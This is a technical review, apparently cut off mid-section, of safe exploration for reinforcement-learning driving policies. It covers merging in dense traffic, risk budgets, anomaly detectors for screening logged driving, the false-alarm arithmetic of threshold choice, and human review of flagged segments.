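# Safe exploration in learning to drive: anomaly detection, human oversight and limits on risk

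## Why a driving policy has to explore, and why that is dangerous

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Exploration is safe if the harm done during learning, not just afterward, stays within limits. In automated driving, the system learns a *policy*, a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can train a policy on *logged data* (recorded driving by people or earlier policies) without any new trials on the road. To get beyond the recordings, the policy has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict well. On a road, a bad trial can injure someone. The usual protections are software that flags unusual situations or blocks risky actions, and a person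 who can take control.

### Merging where there is no gap

If a policy's logged data contain only cautious merges, in which drivers waited on the ramp for a wide gap, the policy is not ready for dense traffic. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates such traffic. Cars on the main road are 4 m long and move at about 5 m/s, and the gaps between them can be under 2 m, so the merging car often gets in only if another driver slows down for it. Each simulated driver has a hidden cooperation level between 0 and 1. The driver's own time to the merge point is multiplied by this level, and the driver yields if the merging car will get there in less than the resulting time. A driver at level 0.5 who is 4 seconds away yields only if the merging car will arrive in less than 2 seconds. A driver at level 0 ignores the merging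 car until it crosses the merge point.

The merging car has to head towards a gap that does not yet exist to find out whether one will open. In one version of the system, the car estimates the probability that each nearby driver is cooperative, and updates it by comparing the driver's movement with what a cooperative and an uncooperative driver would have done. While the merging car stands still, its projected arrival time is infinite, so both types of driver behave identically and the probability does not change.

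Some notation makes the difficulty precise. At each time step $t$ the vehicle is in a *state* $s_t$: here, the positions and speeds of the neighbouring cars, and the merging car's own motion. (Strictly, the policy receives only what its sensors pick up, and the drivers' cooperation levels are not part of that.) It takes an *action* $a_t$, in this case one of seven changes to its acceleration, including a hard brake. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* $r_t$ is a number that scores the step, and the learner tries to maximise the expected *discounted return*

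$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bouton and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95, with a reward of +1 for reaching a point 50 m past the merge and −1 for a collision.

Suppose that a successful merge takes 40 steps and a failed one ends in a collision at step 20 (the step counts are invented, but the rewards and discount are the real ones). Success then has a discounted return of $0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$, a collision $-0.95^{20} \approx -0.36$, and standing still exactly 0. Attempting the merge is better than standing still only if the chance of a collision is below $0.13/(0.13+0.36)$, or about 26%. An untrained policy that acts more or less at random may well collide more often than that, in which case training pushes it towards waiting. When Bouton and colleagues trained a policy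 directly in dense traffic, it did learn to stay in the merge lane, which avoids every collision but never completes the manoeuvre. They addressed this by starting with sparser traffic and gradually raising the density. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020) also reports that standard reinforcement learning fails with gaps of about 2 m, and uses a curriculum in which the other drivers become more sophisticated.

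The learner also has to try actions that it currently rates as inferior. Bouton and colleagues trained their car in a simulator, where the entire run took about 40 minutes and put nobody at risk. They used a common rule: with a small probability, the car takes a random action instead of the one it rates best. That probability falls to 1%, apparently by the halfway point of 3 million training steps. Even at that rate, the second half would include about 15,000 random actions, and one in seven of them, about 2,100, would be the hard brake at 4 m/s². Braking this hard closes a 2 m gap to the car behind in one second ($\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4 \cdot 1^2 = 2$), so a follower who needs a second to react has no room left.

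Dense merging is also hard for methods that plan each move. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports on-ramp tests in which two baseline planners collided in 2 and 5 of 20 runs, and the new method in none. Twenty runs without a collision are weak evidence, though, because a planner that collides 14% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of that result.

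### Why the cost of unsafe events needs its own account

With a single reward, the learner can trade crashes for progress. In the example above, a policy that crashes in one merge out of five still earns a higher return than a policy that waits. Researchers therefore often count unsafe events separately, with a *cost* $c_t$ that equals 1 on a step with a collision or other defined unsafe event and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of an episode is

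$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big],$$

and the task becomes to maximise $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$. The limit $d$ is a *risk budget*. Some papers discount the cost too, but on a road a collision at the end of a trip injures people as badly as one at the start.

The budget can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy used along the way. An unsafe event that happens while the policy is still learning is called a *training violation*. Suppose a policy practises 10,000 merges while its collision rate falls steadily from 5% to 0.1%. The finished policy meets a budget of one collision per thousand merges, but the average collision rate over training was 2.55%, so about 255 collisions happened during training. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in use during episode $k$, final safety depends only on $J_C$ of the last policy, while training safety depends on the sum of $J_C(\pi_k)$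 over all episodes.

Training without violations can also produce a dangerous policy. If a vigilant person stops every dangerous action, the policy may never learn to avoid those actions itself, and it becomes dangerous once that person is no longer supervising.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) observed that much research on safe reinforcement learning delivers a safe policy only after training, and called safety during training an open problem. Four years later, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) still gave extensive and potentially unsafe interaction as the reason learners stay confined to simulators. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues) pointed out that a person who watches constantly can prevent the mistakes, but current algorithms need so many trials that the labour becomes prohibitively expensive.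 Ordinary training also does not guarantee that the final policy is safe. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) acknowledged that its merging policy, whose actions the car executes blindly, might collide, and proposed a separate check on each action before the car executes it.

### What recordings leave out

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives several reasons not to rely on driving logs alone, despite the hazards of exploration. A recorded scene has only one outcome, even where several actions would have been fine. Dangerous deviations and recoveries from them are rare in the logs, and the situations that a learned policy gets into through its own errors do not appear at all. This last problem is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that the policy meets when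 it drives. It most affects *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. A small steering error takes the car to a position that no recorded driver occupied, where the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, and the errors compound.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds that the decision that leads to a crash can come several steps before it, and that expert recordings don't show which of the policy's decisions those will be. The policy may also end up in a position where it can't do what the expert did next. Suppose a driver at 15 m/s starts to brake 40 m behind a queue, at a comfortable 3 m/s², and stops in 37.5 m. A policy that reacts late and is only 15 m from the queue at the same speed needs to brake at 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop, so it would hit the queue if it copied the driver's gentle braking.

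*Offline reinforcement learning* uses the same recordings to learn which actions lead to high return, instead of copying all of them. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as the option when live exploration is costly or risky. But the dataset is fixed, so if no recorded driver pulled into a 2 m gap, the value it assigns to doing so is an extrapolation that the data cannot correct.

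A driving policy can sometimes recover from large deviations even if its training demonstrations contain no recoveries. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) trained a policy on about 3.3 hours of recovery-free demonstrations by an autopilot in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes found its way back to the road after large deviations. However, there was no other traffic, and occasional recovery is weak assurance of safety for a car in traffic. The result also has little bearing on merging, where the difficulty lies in how other drivers respond.

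Results also support the case for exploration. *DriveZero* trained a driving policy from random initial settings, entirely by trial and error in simulations built from real recordings, without copying human drivers. On nuPlan, a benchmark of simulated driving based on real logs, the policy averaged 93.01 points and beat a replay of the recorded human driving on all three test sets. A second policy, which sees only camera images and learned from the first, matched the human drivers' score of 94.8 on another benchmark. These are the company's own figures. The other cars in the nuPlan tests follow a simple car-following rule, so the tests measure how well the policy handles a vehicle in predictable traffic more than how well it negotiates with unfamiliar drivers.

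### Where the trials can take place

In a simulator, a driving error only wastes computing time. *DriveZero* ran up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors, and a collision there ended the run and subtracted from the reward. *RefineDrive* (2026) runs an already trained policy through the training scenarios to find failures, keeps every planned path that ends in an at-fault collision or leaves the drivable area, and trains on corrections. But *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that simulations tend to neglect errors in how the vehicle executes commands, and so overestimate real safety margins, while coarse time steps can hide failures that depend on timing. *DriveZero* also acknowledges that replayed or rule-based cars do not respond as real drivers do, and for its real-world vehicles it let the learning policy control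 some of the surrounding cars as well. Realistic traffic is central to the merge, because the policy has to learn how willing other drivers are to yield, and in a simulator that willingness is the programmer's assumption.

A closed course adds real tyres, brakes and sensor delays. An error there can wreck a vehicle or hurt the test crew, but it should not endanger the public. The other traffic is dummies or drivers who know they are in a test, so engineers can learn whether the car stops in time but much less about whether an impatient commuter will let it merge.

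When a policy learns on a public road with a safety driver, its errors can harm people who never agreed to take part. *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (Emami, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports that California suspended the test permit of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman along the road, and that Waymo recalled vehicles after two of them hit the same tow truck within minutes. The paper does not suggest that these cars were trying out actions in order to learn. A policy that does so deliberately is riskier from the start, and its safety depends on how well its developers can restrict what it tries.

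### A scheme in two phases

In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention*, Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2022) propose one way to combine driving logs, human oversight and exploration. They assume that bad demonstrations make a policy less safe and that letting a vehicle explore entirely by itself is infeasible. Their central concept is the *anomaly*, a situation or action that departs from what is normal in the data, whether or not it is dangerous.

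The non-exploratory phase uses only existing data. An *anomaly detector*, a model that scores how unusual a sample is, picks outliers from the logs, and a person labels each one correct or erroneous. Correct samples train the policy. Erroneous samples and a model of the environment's dynamics (which state is likely to follow a given state and action) train an *anomaly predictor*. This predictor estimates whether a proposed action will lead to an anomaly in the next moments. In the exploratory phase, the vehicle interacts with its environment, and the predictor's score influences which action the vehicle takes, either by ranking the policy's options or by bringing in an *overseer*, a person or expert policy that can take control.

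Human labels matter because a detector will tend to flag an assertive but competent merge into tight traffic, which is rare in cautious logs. If the engineers discarded everything unusual, they would delete the examples the policy most needs. But the person sees only what the detector flags. Suppose that 100,000 logged samples include 200 erroneous ones, and that the detector flags 1,000 samples, including 120 of the erroneous ones. If the person recognises 110 of these, 90 bad samples stay in the policy's training data, and the anomaly predictor has 110 examples of danger to learn from.

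The scheme is an untested proposal. Rajendran and colleagues call their work a position paper in the abstract, and dblp's index of the workshop's proceedings, *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022), lists it among the posters. Their presentation names data quality and quantity, safety, performance and user trust as evaluation criteria but gives no experimental results. Other groups have tested parts of the idea separately. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) used anomaly detection to predict when a simulated self-driving car was about to misbehave. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained a group of models to imitate a person's decisions to block an action. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had a person intervene while a driving policy explored. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in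 Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that hands control to an expert policy when a predicted "fear" value crosses a threshold. Success in one part does not show that the whole chain works, because a predictor trained on poorly screened data can undermine a good rule for choosing actions.

The policy has to explore because logs contain few dangerous moments, but the predictor meant to keep exploration safe also learns about danger from those logs. The dynamics model helps only as far as it stays accurate outside familiar driving. One way to reduce this problem is to keep training the predictor during exploration. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) did this with robots, treating each human intervention as a sign of an approaching error so that the predictor could learn without the robot having to fail. For a car, the predictor's quality would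 then depend on the overseer intervening at the right moments, and at the start of exploration the predictor would still have learned only from the labelled logs.

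## Screening logged driving for anomalies

Rajendran and colleagues' scheme first runs an anomaly detector over the logs. Engineers cut the recordings into short segments, and the detector gives each segment a *score* that is higher the more the segment differs from the rest. A person reviews the segments that score above a chosen threshold, and the others go into the training data without review. Screening therefore finds only errors that raise the score above the threshold, and detectors compute the score in very different ways.

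### External and internal anomalies

Bogdoll's doctoral dissertation, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), divides anomalies by where they originate. An *external anomaly* is something in the vehicle's surroundings that is improbable given the training data. It can be an unknown object, such as lost cargo on the road, a known object in an odd place, such as a person on a billboard, or a pattern that shows only over time, such as another car's sudden braking. An *internal anomaly* originates in the vehicle's own system and leads to a wrong output, whatever the scene looks like. Its causes include faulty labels in the training data, the design of the model, and a mismatch between the training data and the place where the car drives. The anomaly is only internal if a model classifies an ordinary walking pedestrian as standing still, but it is both internal and external if the model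 misses a pedestrian in a costume that the training data never contained.

Some errors in driving logs fit neither category well. An earlier policy's bad actions are internal anomalies of that policy, but when a person brakes too late behind an ordinary queue, nothing is wrong with the surroundings or the software. Behaviour cloning will still copy the late braking. Screening therefore has to score the driver's actions as well as the scene, but most research covers only the scene. Of the 39 detectors in Bogdoll's survey, 24 use only camera images. Only eight use abstracted data instead of raw sensor readings, and those are the ones that focus on unusual behaviour over time.

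### Reconstruction, likelihood and disagreement

An *autoencoder* consists of two neural networks. The encoder $E$ compresses a segment $x$ into a short list of numbers, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the segment from that list. Training adjusts both networks until they rebuild the logged segments as closely as possible, and the score is the error that remains:

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2.$$

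A short list of numbers cannot hold every detail, so the networks learn the regularities of common driving and rebuild rare patterns badly. But if the list is too long, the networks can copy anything, including anomalies. A busy but harmless street is also harder to rebuild than an empty road on which the driver is slowly drifting out of the lane.

A *density model* estimates how probable each segment is, and the score is the negative logarithm of that probability:

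$$s_{\text{dens}}(x) = -\log p(x).$$

Suppose the gaps into which recorded drivers merged are normally distributed with mean 30 m and standard deviation 8 m. A merge that lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean then scores $z^2/2$ more than the most typical merge. A competent driver who takes a 6 m gap is 3 standard deviations away and scores 4.5 more, while a driver who merges into a 28 m gap without looking scores only 0.03 more. Real density models combine many variables, but if the log does not show where the driver looked, no threshold can separate the second driver from careful drivers who take similar gaps.

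An *ensemble* is a group of $K$ models that engineers train for the same task from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The score is the spread of their outputs $f_k(x)$ around the mean $\bar f(x)$:

$$s_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

If five models predict accelerations of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s² for the moment before the 6 m merge, the mean is 0 and the score is 1.7. In ordinary lane-following, where the predictions might all agree to within 0.1 m/s², the score would be below 0.01. The spread should reflect *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. More data does not reduce *aleatoric* uncertainty, such as where a pedestrian will be in several seconds. Bogdoll notes that separating the two remains difficult and that methods using several models or several passes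 are slow. Speed matters less when screening recorded data than in a moving car.

The same ensemble can also score the recorded driver's actions. If all five models predict braking at about 1.5 m/s² and the driver accelerated at 2 m/s², the action was unusual even though the scene was ordinary. This method misses errors that are common in the logs. If many recorded drivers follow too closely, the models' predictions match one another and the drivers' actions, so nobody is flagged. Autoencoders and density models have the same weakness because they also learn what is normal from the data they are supposed to screen.

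### A world model as the standard of normal

A *world model* learns to predict what the sensors will record next, given past recordings and the vehicle's own actions. The simplest anomaly score is the distance between the prediction and the actual recording. Bogdoll built a more elaborate detector on a world model that combines camera images with *lidar* (laser measurements of distance). The training data were 300,000 frames from the CARLA simulator, with no human labels and no anomalies.

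The detector first uses the world model to reconstruct the current camera image $x$ as $\hat x$, and measures the difference between them in several ways. The most successful is the *perceptual difference*, which passes both images through an existing image-recognition network and compares what its layers extract:

$$\Delta_{\text{PD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{M_i} \lVert F^i(x) - F^i(\hat x) \rVert_1,$$

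where $F^i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $M_i$ the number of values in it. A separate *temporal difference* compares the current reconstruction with $n$ earlier predictions of the same moment:

$$\Delta_{\text{TD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_{\text{ABS}}(\hat x_{t-i}, \hat x_t),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ABS}}$ is the average absolute difference in colour. The detector scales the difference maps to a common range and adds them with weights that sum to 1. Finally it divides the image into objects, using a segmentation model, and gives each object the average score of its pixels.

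The test had 16 simulated scenarios with a static anomaly, such as an animal standing on the street. Bogdoll compared the detector with MNAD, an earlier label-free method based on an autoencoder. *Average precision* summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal pixels flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous ones. *AUROC* is the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

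| Method | Average precision | False alarms at 95% detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAD | 6.4% | 89.6% | 62.0% |
| Perceptual difference, no objects | 10.9% | 32.9% | 79.5% |
| With objects from a label-free segmentation model | 18.9% | 56.7% | 64.8% |
| With objects from a model trained on labels | 18.9% | 42.3% | 71.9% |
| With perfect object outlines | 29.9% | 16.9% | 83.2% |

Bogdoll's detector beats MNAD on every measure, although MNAD trained on only 2,725 frames. Grouping pixels into objects raises average precision, but with either real segmentation model it also increases the false alarms needed to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, probably because a bad outline averages an odd object together with the road around it. Even with perfect outlines, the detector flags a sixth of the normal pixels to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. When Bogdoll kept only the highest-scoring object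 in each image, that object was often an ordinary one.

The temporal difference by itself was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 53% before grouping. Every anomaly in the test was stationary, so this score does not show that prediction fails on unusual behaviour. The test also gives no evidence that the detector would find behaviour that unfolds over time, such as late braking or lane drift.

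*Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) comes closer to scoring behaviour. Its small world model takes structured data about road users and predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of an image. The model uses no labels, yet its prediction error is higher for unprotected turns and crosswalks than for lane-following and stationary traffic. This is useful for picking varied training data, but most turns and crosswalks in a log contain no driving mistakes.

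### Two models that should agree

To find internal anomalies, Bogdoll compares two models that classify each lidar point as belonging to a moving or a stationary object. The first model learned from human labels. The second learned without them, by predicting how each point will move between one scan and the next. After correcting for the vehicle's own motion, the second model groups neighbouring points and keeps groups whose speeds are consistent. It then groups the remaining points by direction and speed, and classifies a group as moving if its median speed is above 1.1 m/s, a typical walking pace. Any point on which the two models disagree is a possible failure of one of them.

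The two models classified about 5% of the points differently on 20,350 frames of ordinary driving from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in Karlsruhe. Bogdoll inspected the results by eye because no correct labels existed for these frames. The failures came *most often in seemingly normal situations*. The label-trained model classified walking pedestrians and a moving cyclist as stationary, and a parked car as moving. It repeatedly made errors at red lights and with cars parked directly ahead. The other model made errors when the recording car turned or drove over speed bumps, and it often classified fast oncoming motorway traffic as stationary. A detector that scores how strange a scene looks would be unlikely to flag any of these failures.

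On another dataset, in which people had marked external anomalies, the models disagreed on 26% to 30% of the points. Only about 13% of the disputed points belonged to a marked anomaly, and the disagreements covered only 26% of the anomalous points. Disagreement is therefore a poor way to find strange objects, though it does find failures that other methods would miss. It also misses errors that both models make, as in one scene where both classified two walking pedestrians as stationary.

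The same principle applies to driving decisions. Bogdoll describes later work by Kaljavesi and colleagues, who compared a conventional driving system made of separate modules with one that learned to drive directly from sensor data, looking for moments when the two planned clearly different paths or speeds. This helps in screening logs because it tests what the car would do, so a perception error that doesn't change the plan is not flagged.

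### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) ties the score to the driving task. Its detector monitors a model that predicts where other road users will go. If a car predicted to stay in its lane turns instead, the error is harmless when the car turns away from the automated vehicle but matters when it turns into the vehicle's path. The detector accounts for this difference with a *cost function*, which is high when the situation is bad for the vehicle, for example when another car is close and approaching.

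The detector draws $M$ possible futures from the prediction model, computes the cost of each, and sorts the costs from lowest to highest. When the moment arrives, it computes the observed cost $c^\star$ and raises a flag if

$$c^\star \ge \hat c^{(M-n)},$$

where $\hat c^{(M-n)}$ is the predicted cost at rank $M-n$. With $n=0$, the observed cost has to be at least as high as every predicted one. The authors define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top fraction $p$ of the predicted distribution, and prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most

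$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i}.$$

For $p=0.05$ and $n=0$, the bound on false alarms is $0.95^M$, which falls just below 5% with 59 samples. The bound on misses is one minus this, or about 95%, which guarantees almost nothing. With $n=6$, the bound on misses falls to 3%, but the bound on false alarms rises to 97%. Both error rates were low at once in the experiments, so the weakness is more in the proof than in the detector.

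Farid and colleagues ran several detectors over 3,890 stretches of driving by human experts. The logs contained no collisions, and the authors judged none of the scenes unsafe.

| Detector | What raises a flag | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Another road user moves in a way the prediction model rated improbable | 58.5% |
| Time-to-collision | At current speeds and headings, a collision is less than 1 second away | 17.4% |
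| Reachability | A collision is possible if the other road user behaves adversarially | 8.8% |
| Task-relevant (four versions) | The driving cost is worse than predicted | 5.4% to 6.4% |

The likelihood detector flagged more than half of a dataset in which nothing dangerous happened. This is partly due to the threshold, since a stricter one would have flagged less. To avoid that problem, a second experiment compared the detectors across all thresholds on 2,568 hand-labelled stretches of driving. The likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.95 for the proposed detector. At its best setting, the proposed detector missed 7.9% of the harmful prediction errors and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the other stretches. Only 3.5% of the stretches, about 90, contained a harmful error, so it would produce about 83 correct flags and 208 false ones. The likelihood detector would produce about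 68 correct flags and 1,140 false ones.

These results are four years old and depend on one prediction model, Trajectron++. A more accurate model would probably assign low probability to fewer ordinary movements. More recent results for prediction error are somewhat better. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) found that large prediction errors on NGSIM, a public dataset of recorded American traffic, often coincide with higher crash risk, measured indirectly. Scoring a segment by its largest error worked better than scoring it by its average error. For example, if one 50-step segment has errors of 0.1 except for three steps at 4, and another has a constant error of 0.5, the average ranks the second segment higher (0.5 against 0.33), although the first contains the sudden event.

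That comparison uses proxies for danger, and logs rarely contain anything better. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) also evaluates its detector against a proxy, because labelling extreme scenarios by hand is impractical. A good score on such a test shows that the detector's results match the proxy, which may miss a driver's error.

### Learning what bad decisions lead to

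Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use crashes to teach a detector which decisions matter. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The authors add increasing amounts of noise to a competent simulated driver, which gives them drives that they can rank from worst to best. A network then learns a reward $\hat r(s)$ for each state $s$, so that better drives get a higher total. For two drives $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the estimated probability that $\tau_j$ is the better one is

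$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat r(s)}.$$

If the totals are 5 and 7, this gives the second drive an 88% chance of being better.

Next, the authors label each drive by whether it ended in a crash or off the road. They cut a random stretch off the end and make many shorter copies, each with the full drive's label. A second network has to predict the outcome from the observations, actions and learned rewards in these copies. Since the crash itself is often missing, the network has to pick up earlier signs of trouble, and nobody needs to label the individual mistakes.

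Bastola and colleagues tested the method on more than 14,000 simulated drives, using rules to mark zigzagging, sudden braking, sudden turns, lane-switching and tailgating as anomalous. The method detected 90.2% of the anomalous drives, and 75.4% of its flags were correct. A conventional network with the same crash labels detected only 50.8%, though 92.5% of its flags were correct. But some of the marked behaviour was merely uncomfortable, because the rule for sudden turns uses a limit of 0.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, taken from research on passenger discomfort. To use the method on real logs, engineers would need recorded crashes, or a simulator whose crashes resemble real ones.

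The published figures imply that about 44% of the test drives were anomalous and the method flagged about 23% of the normal ones. If only one drive in 10,000 were anomalous, about one flag in 2,500 would be correct at the same error rates.

### Why most flags are false

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose a log has 1,000,000 segments, of which 100 are erroneous. A detector catches 95% of the erroneous segments and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. It then flags 95 erroneous segments and 9,999 normal ones ($0.01 \times 999{,}900$). Of the 10,094 flags, fewer than 1% are correct, and 5 erroneous segments pass into the training data undetected.

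In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the segments is erroneous, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When errors are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate $f$. Raising detection from 95% to 99% finds four more errors but leaves that share just under 1%. Reducing $f$ to 0.1% raises the share to almost 9% and, at one minute per flag, shortens the review from 168 hours to 18.

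The 5 missed errors are very hard to find afterwards because they are among 989,906 segments that nobody looked at. If engineers check 1,000 of these at random, the chance of finding even one error is about 0.5%, so they learn almost nothing about how many errors the detector missed if they find none.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more errors and sends more normal segments to review. If one review costs $c_r$ and one missed error costs $c_m$, the total cost at threshold $\theta$ is

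$$C(\theta) = c_r \cdot \text{flags}(\theta) + c_m \cdot \text{misses}(\theta),$$

and the best threshold is the one with the lowest total. Equivalently, a segment is worth reviewing if its probability of being erroneous is higher than $c_r/c_m$. Both rules assume that the reviewer recognises every error among the flags. If reviewers overlook some, each review is worth less.

The table applies this to the same million segments, at $1 per review and with three invented settings.

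| Threshold | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Flags | Total if a miss costs $100 | If it costs $1,000 | If it costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 0.1% | 1,080 | $3,080 | $21,080 | $401,080 |
| Middle | 95 | 1% | 10,094 | $10,594 | $15,094 | $110,094 |
| Loose | 99 | 5% | 50,094 | $50,194 | $51,094 | $70,094 |

Each setting is the cheapest at one of the three prices. Moving from strict to middle requires 9,014 more reviews to find 15 more errors, which costs about $600 per additional error. Moving from middle to loose costs $10,000 per additional error.

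The harm from a missed anomaly is the hardest number to estimate, and it depends on how the data is used. Five bad segments in a million may barely affect a policy trained by behaviour cloning, but losing 5 of the anomaly predictor's 100 examples of danger is more serious, especially if they are the only ones of their kind. One solution is to set a lower threshold for segments with pedestrians or high speeds, where a missed error could do the most harm.

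The detection rate is an estimate. If engineers test a detector on 20 known errors and it catches 19, the observed rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. At 75%, the middle setting would miss 25 errors instead of 5.

### How a detector's decay shows

A detector can become unreliable when the fleet moves to a new city, gets new sensors or changes its software. The most visible sign is a change in the share of segments it flags. If that share jumps from its usual 1% to 3%, either the driving has changed or the detector no longer fits the data.

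A steady number of flags is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In the example above, a detector that stopped catching any errors but kept its false-alarm rate would produce 9,999 flags instead of 10,094, a drop of less than 1%, which is about the size of ordinary random variation. Reviewers would eventually notice that they were finding no errors, but they might just as easily conclude that the driving had improved.

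Bogdoll's comparison of two models shows that the rate of disagreement between them can stay the same while detection gets much worse. On scenes with marked anomalies, the models disagreed on 26.8% of the points in KITTI data and 26.3% in data from nuScenes, whose lidar produces far fewer points. But the share of anomalous points that the method caught fell from 29% on KITTI to 1% on nuScenes, although the nuScenes sample was small, at 71 frames. The output of the label-trained model revealed the problem, because it classified practically nothing as moving. Engineers should therefore monitor each model's outputs as well as the flags.

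A world model that predicts compressed descriptions of scenes can learn to give every scene the same description. Its predictions are then always right, and every anomaly score is close to zero. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* prevents this collapse with a slowly updated copy of the network, and its experiments confirm that the useful signal depends on that mechanism. With a fixed threshold, engineers could notice a collapse because the flags would suddenly stop. If they always send the top 1% of scores to review, the number of flags stays the same and the collapse is hidden.

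A more direct test is to mix known errors into each new batch and count how many the detector flags. If it normally catches 95 of 100, the count typically varies by about 2 by chance, so a result of 85 is a clear warning. The planted errors have to stay out of the training data, or the detector may learn to treat them as normal. They also need to come from the new city or sensor, because a detector can keep catching errors in old recordings long after it stops working on new ones.

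## Having people label the flagged samples

At the middle threshold in the example above, the detector flags 10,094 segments, of which 95 contain a driving error. A person has to sort the flagged segments into bad driving, which will train the anomaly predictor, and merely rare driving, which will train the policy.

### What the reviewer sees and decides

How well a reviewer can judge a recording depends largely on the carmaker's or robotaxi company's tools. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how labellers at Waymo review 20-second recordings of rare situations. The labellers see the camera images, the map and the positions of all road users, and can move back and forth in time. They watch the whole recording first, then pick the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible and note why they chose it. This frame also helps reviewers judge logged driving, because it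 separates what the driver could have known from what happened next. For example, a driver who brakes for a child stepping out from behind a van hasn't braked late if nobody could have seen the child sooner.

*The Case for Negative Data* (2025) uses a simpler interface, in which people see only a single image and a text summary, then classify each of ten possible actions as safe, unsafe or reasonable. This produces labels for actions the driver didn't take, but the image can't show how fast the car behind is approaching.

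Labelers can mark each flagged segment as *correct*, *erroneous* or *undecidable*, and rate the severity of each error. The label should describe the driver's decision, since good drivers also get into dangerous situations. *Drive Video Analysis for the Detection of Traffic Near-Miss Incidents* (2018), which uses recordings from more than 100 taxis, defines a near-miss as an event in which braking or steering avoided an accident. A driver who swerves around a car that ran a red light has therefore had a near-miss, but the label should be *correct* because the driver responded well.

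Reviewers use *Undecidable* when they can't tell from a segment what they need to know, such as whether the driver checked a mirror. Without this option, they have to guess. Engineers can leave these segments out of both training sets or pass them to a more experienced reviewer. They should check which manoeuvres the segments contain, because the policy won't learn a manoeuvre if every example of it is left out.

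Suppose a lorry has stopped in its lane beside a solid centre line. The driver behind it checks that the oncoming lane is clear, crosses the line and passes. Like a competent merge into a tight gap, this is a rare example that the policy needs, because a policy trained without it may wait behind the lorry indefinitely. A reviewer who goes by the road markings will wrongly label it erroneous. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about leaving the road, which common automatic scores penalise heavily even though it can be the right way to avoid an accident.

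Sometimes waiting and passing are both acceptable, so *CoLT-Drive* (2026) let three reviewers mark several actions as acceptable for the same scene. They agreed less about road hazards than about other scenes, which the paper attributes to genuine ambiguity about whether to stay in the lane or steer around the hazard.

### Spending a limited budget

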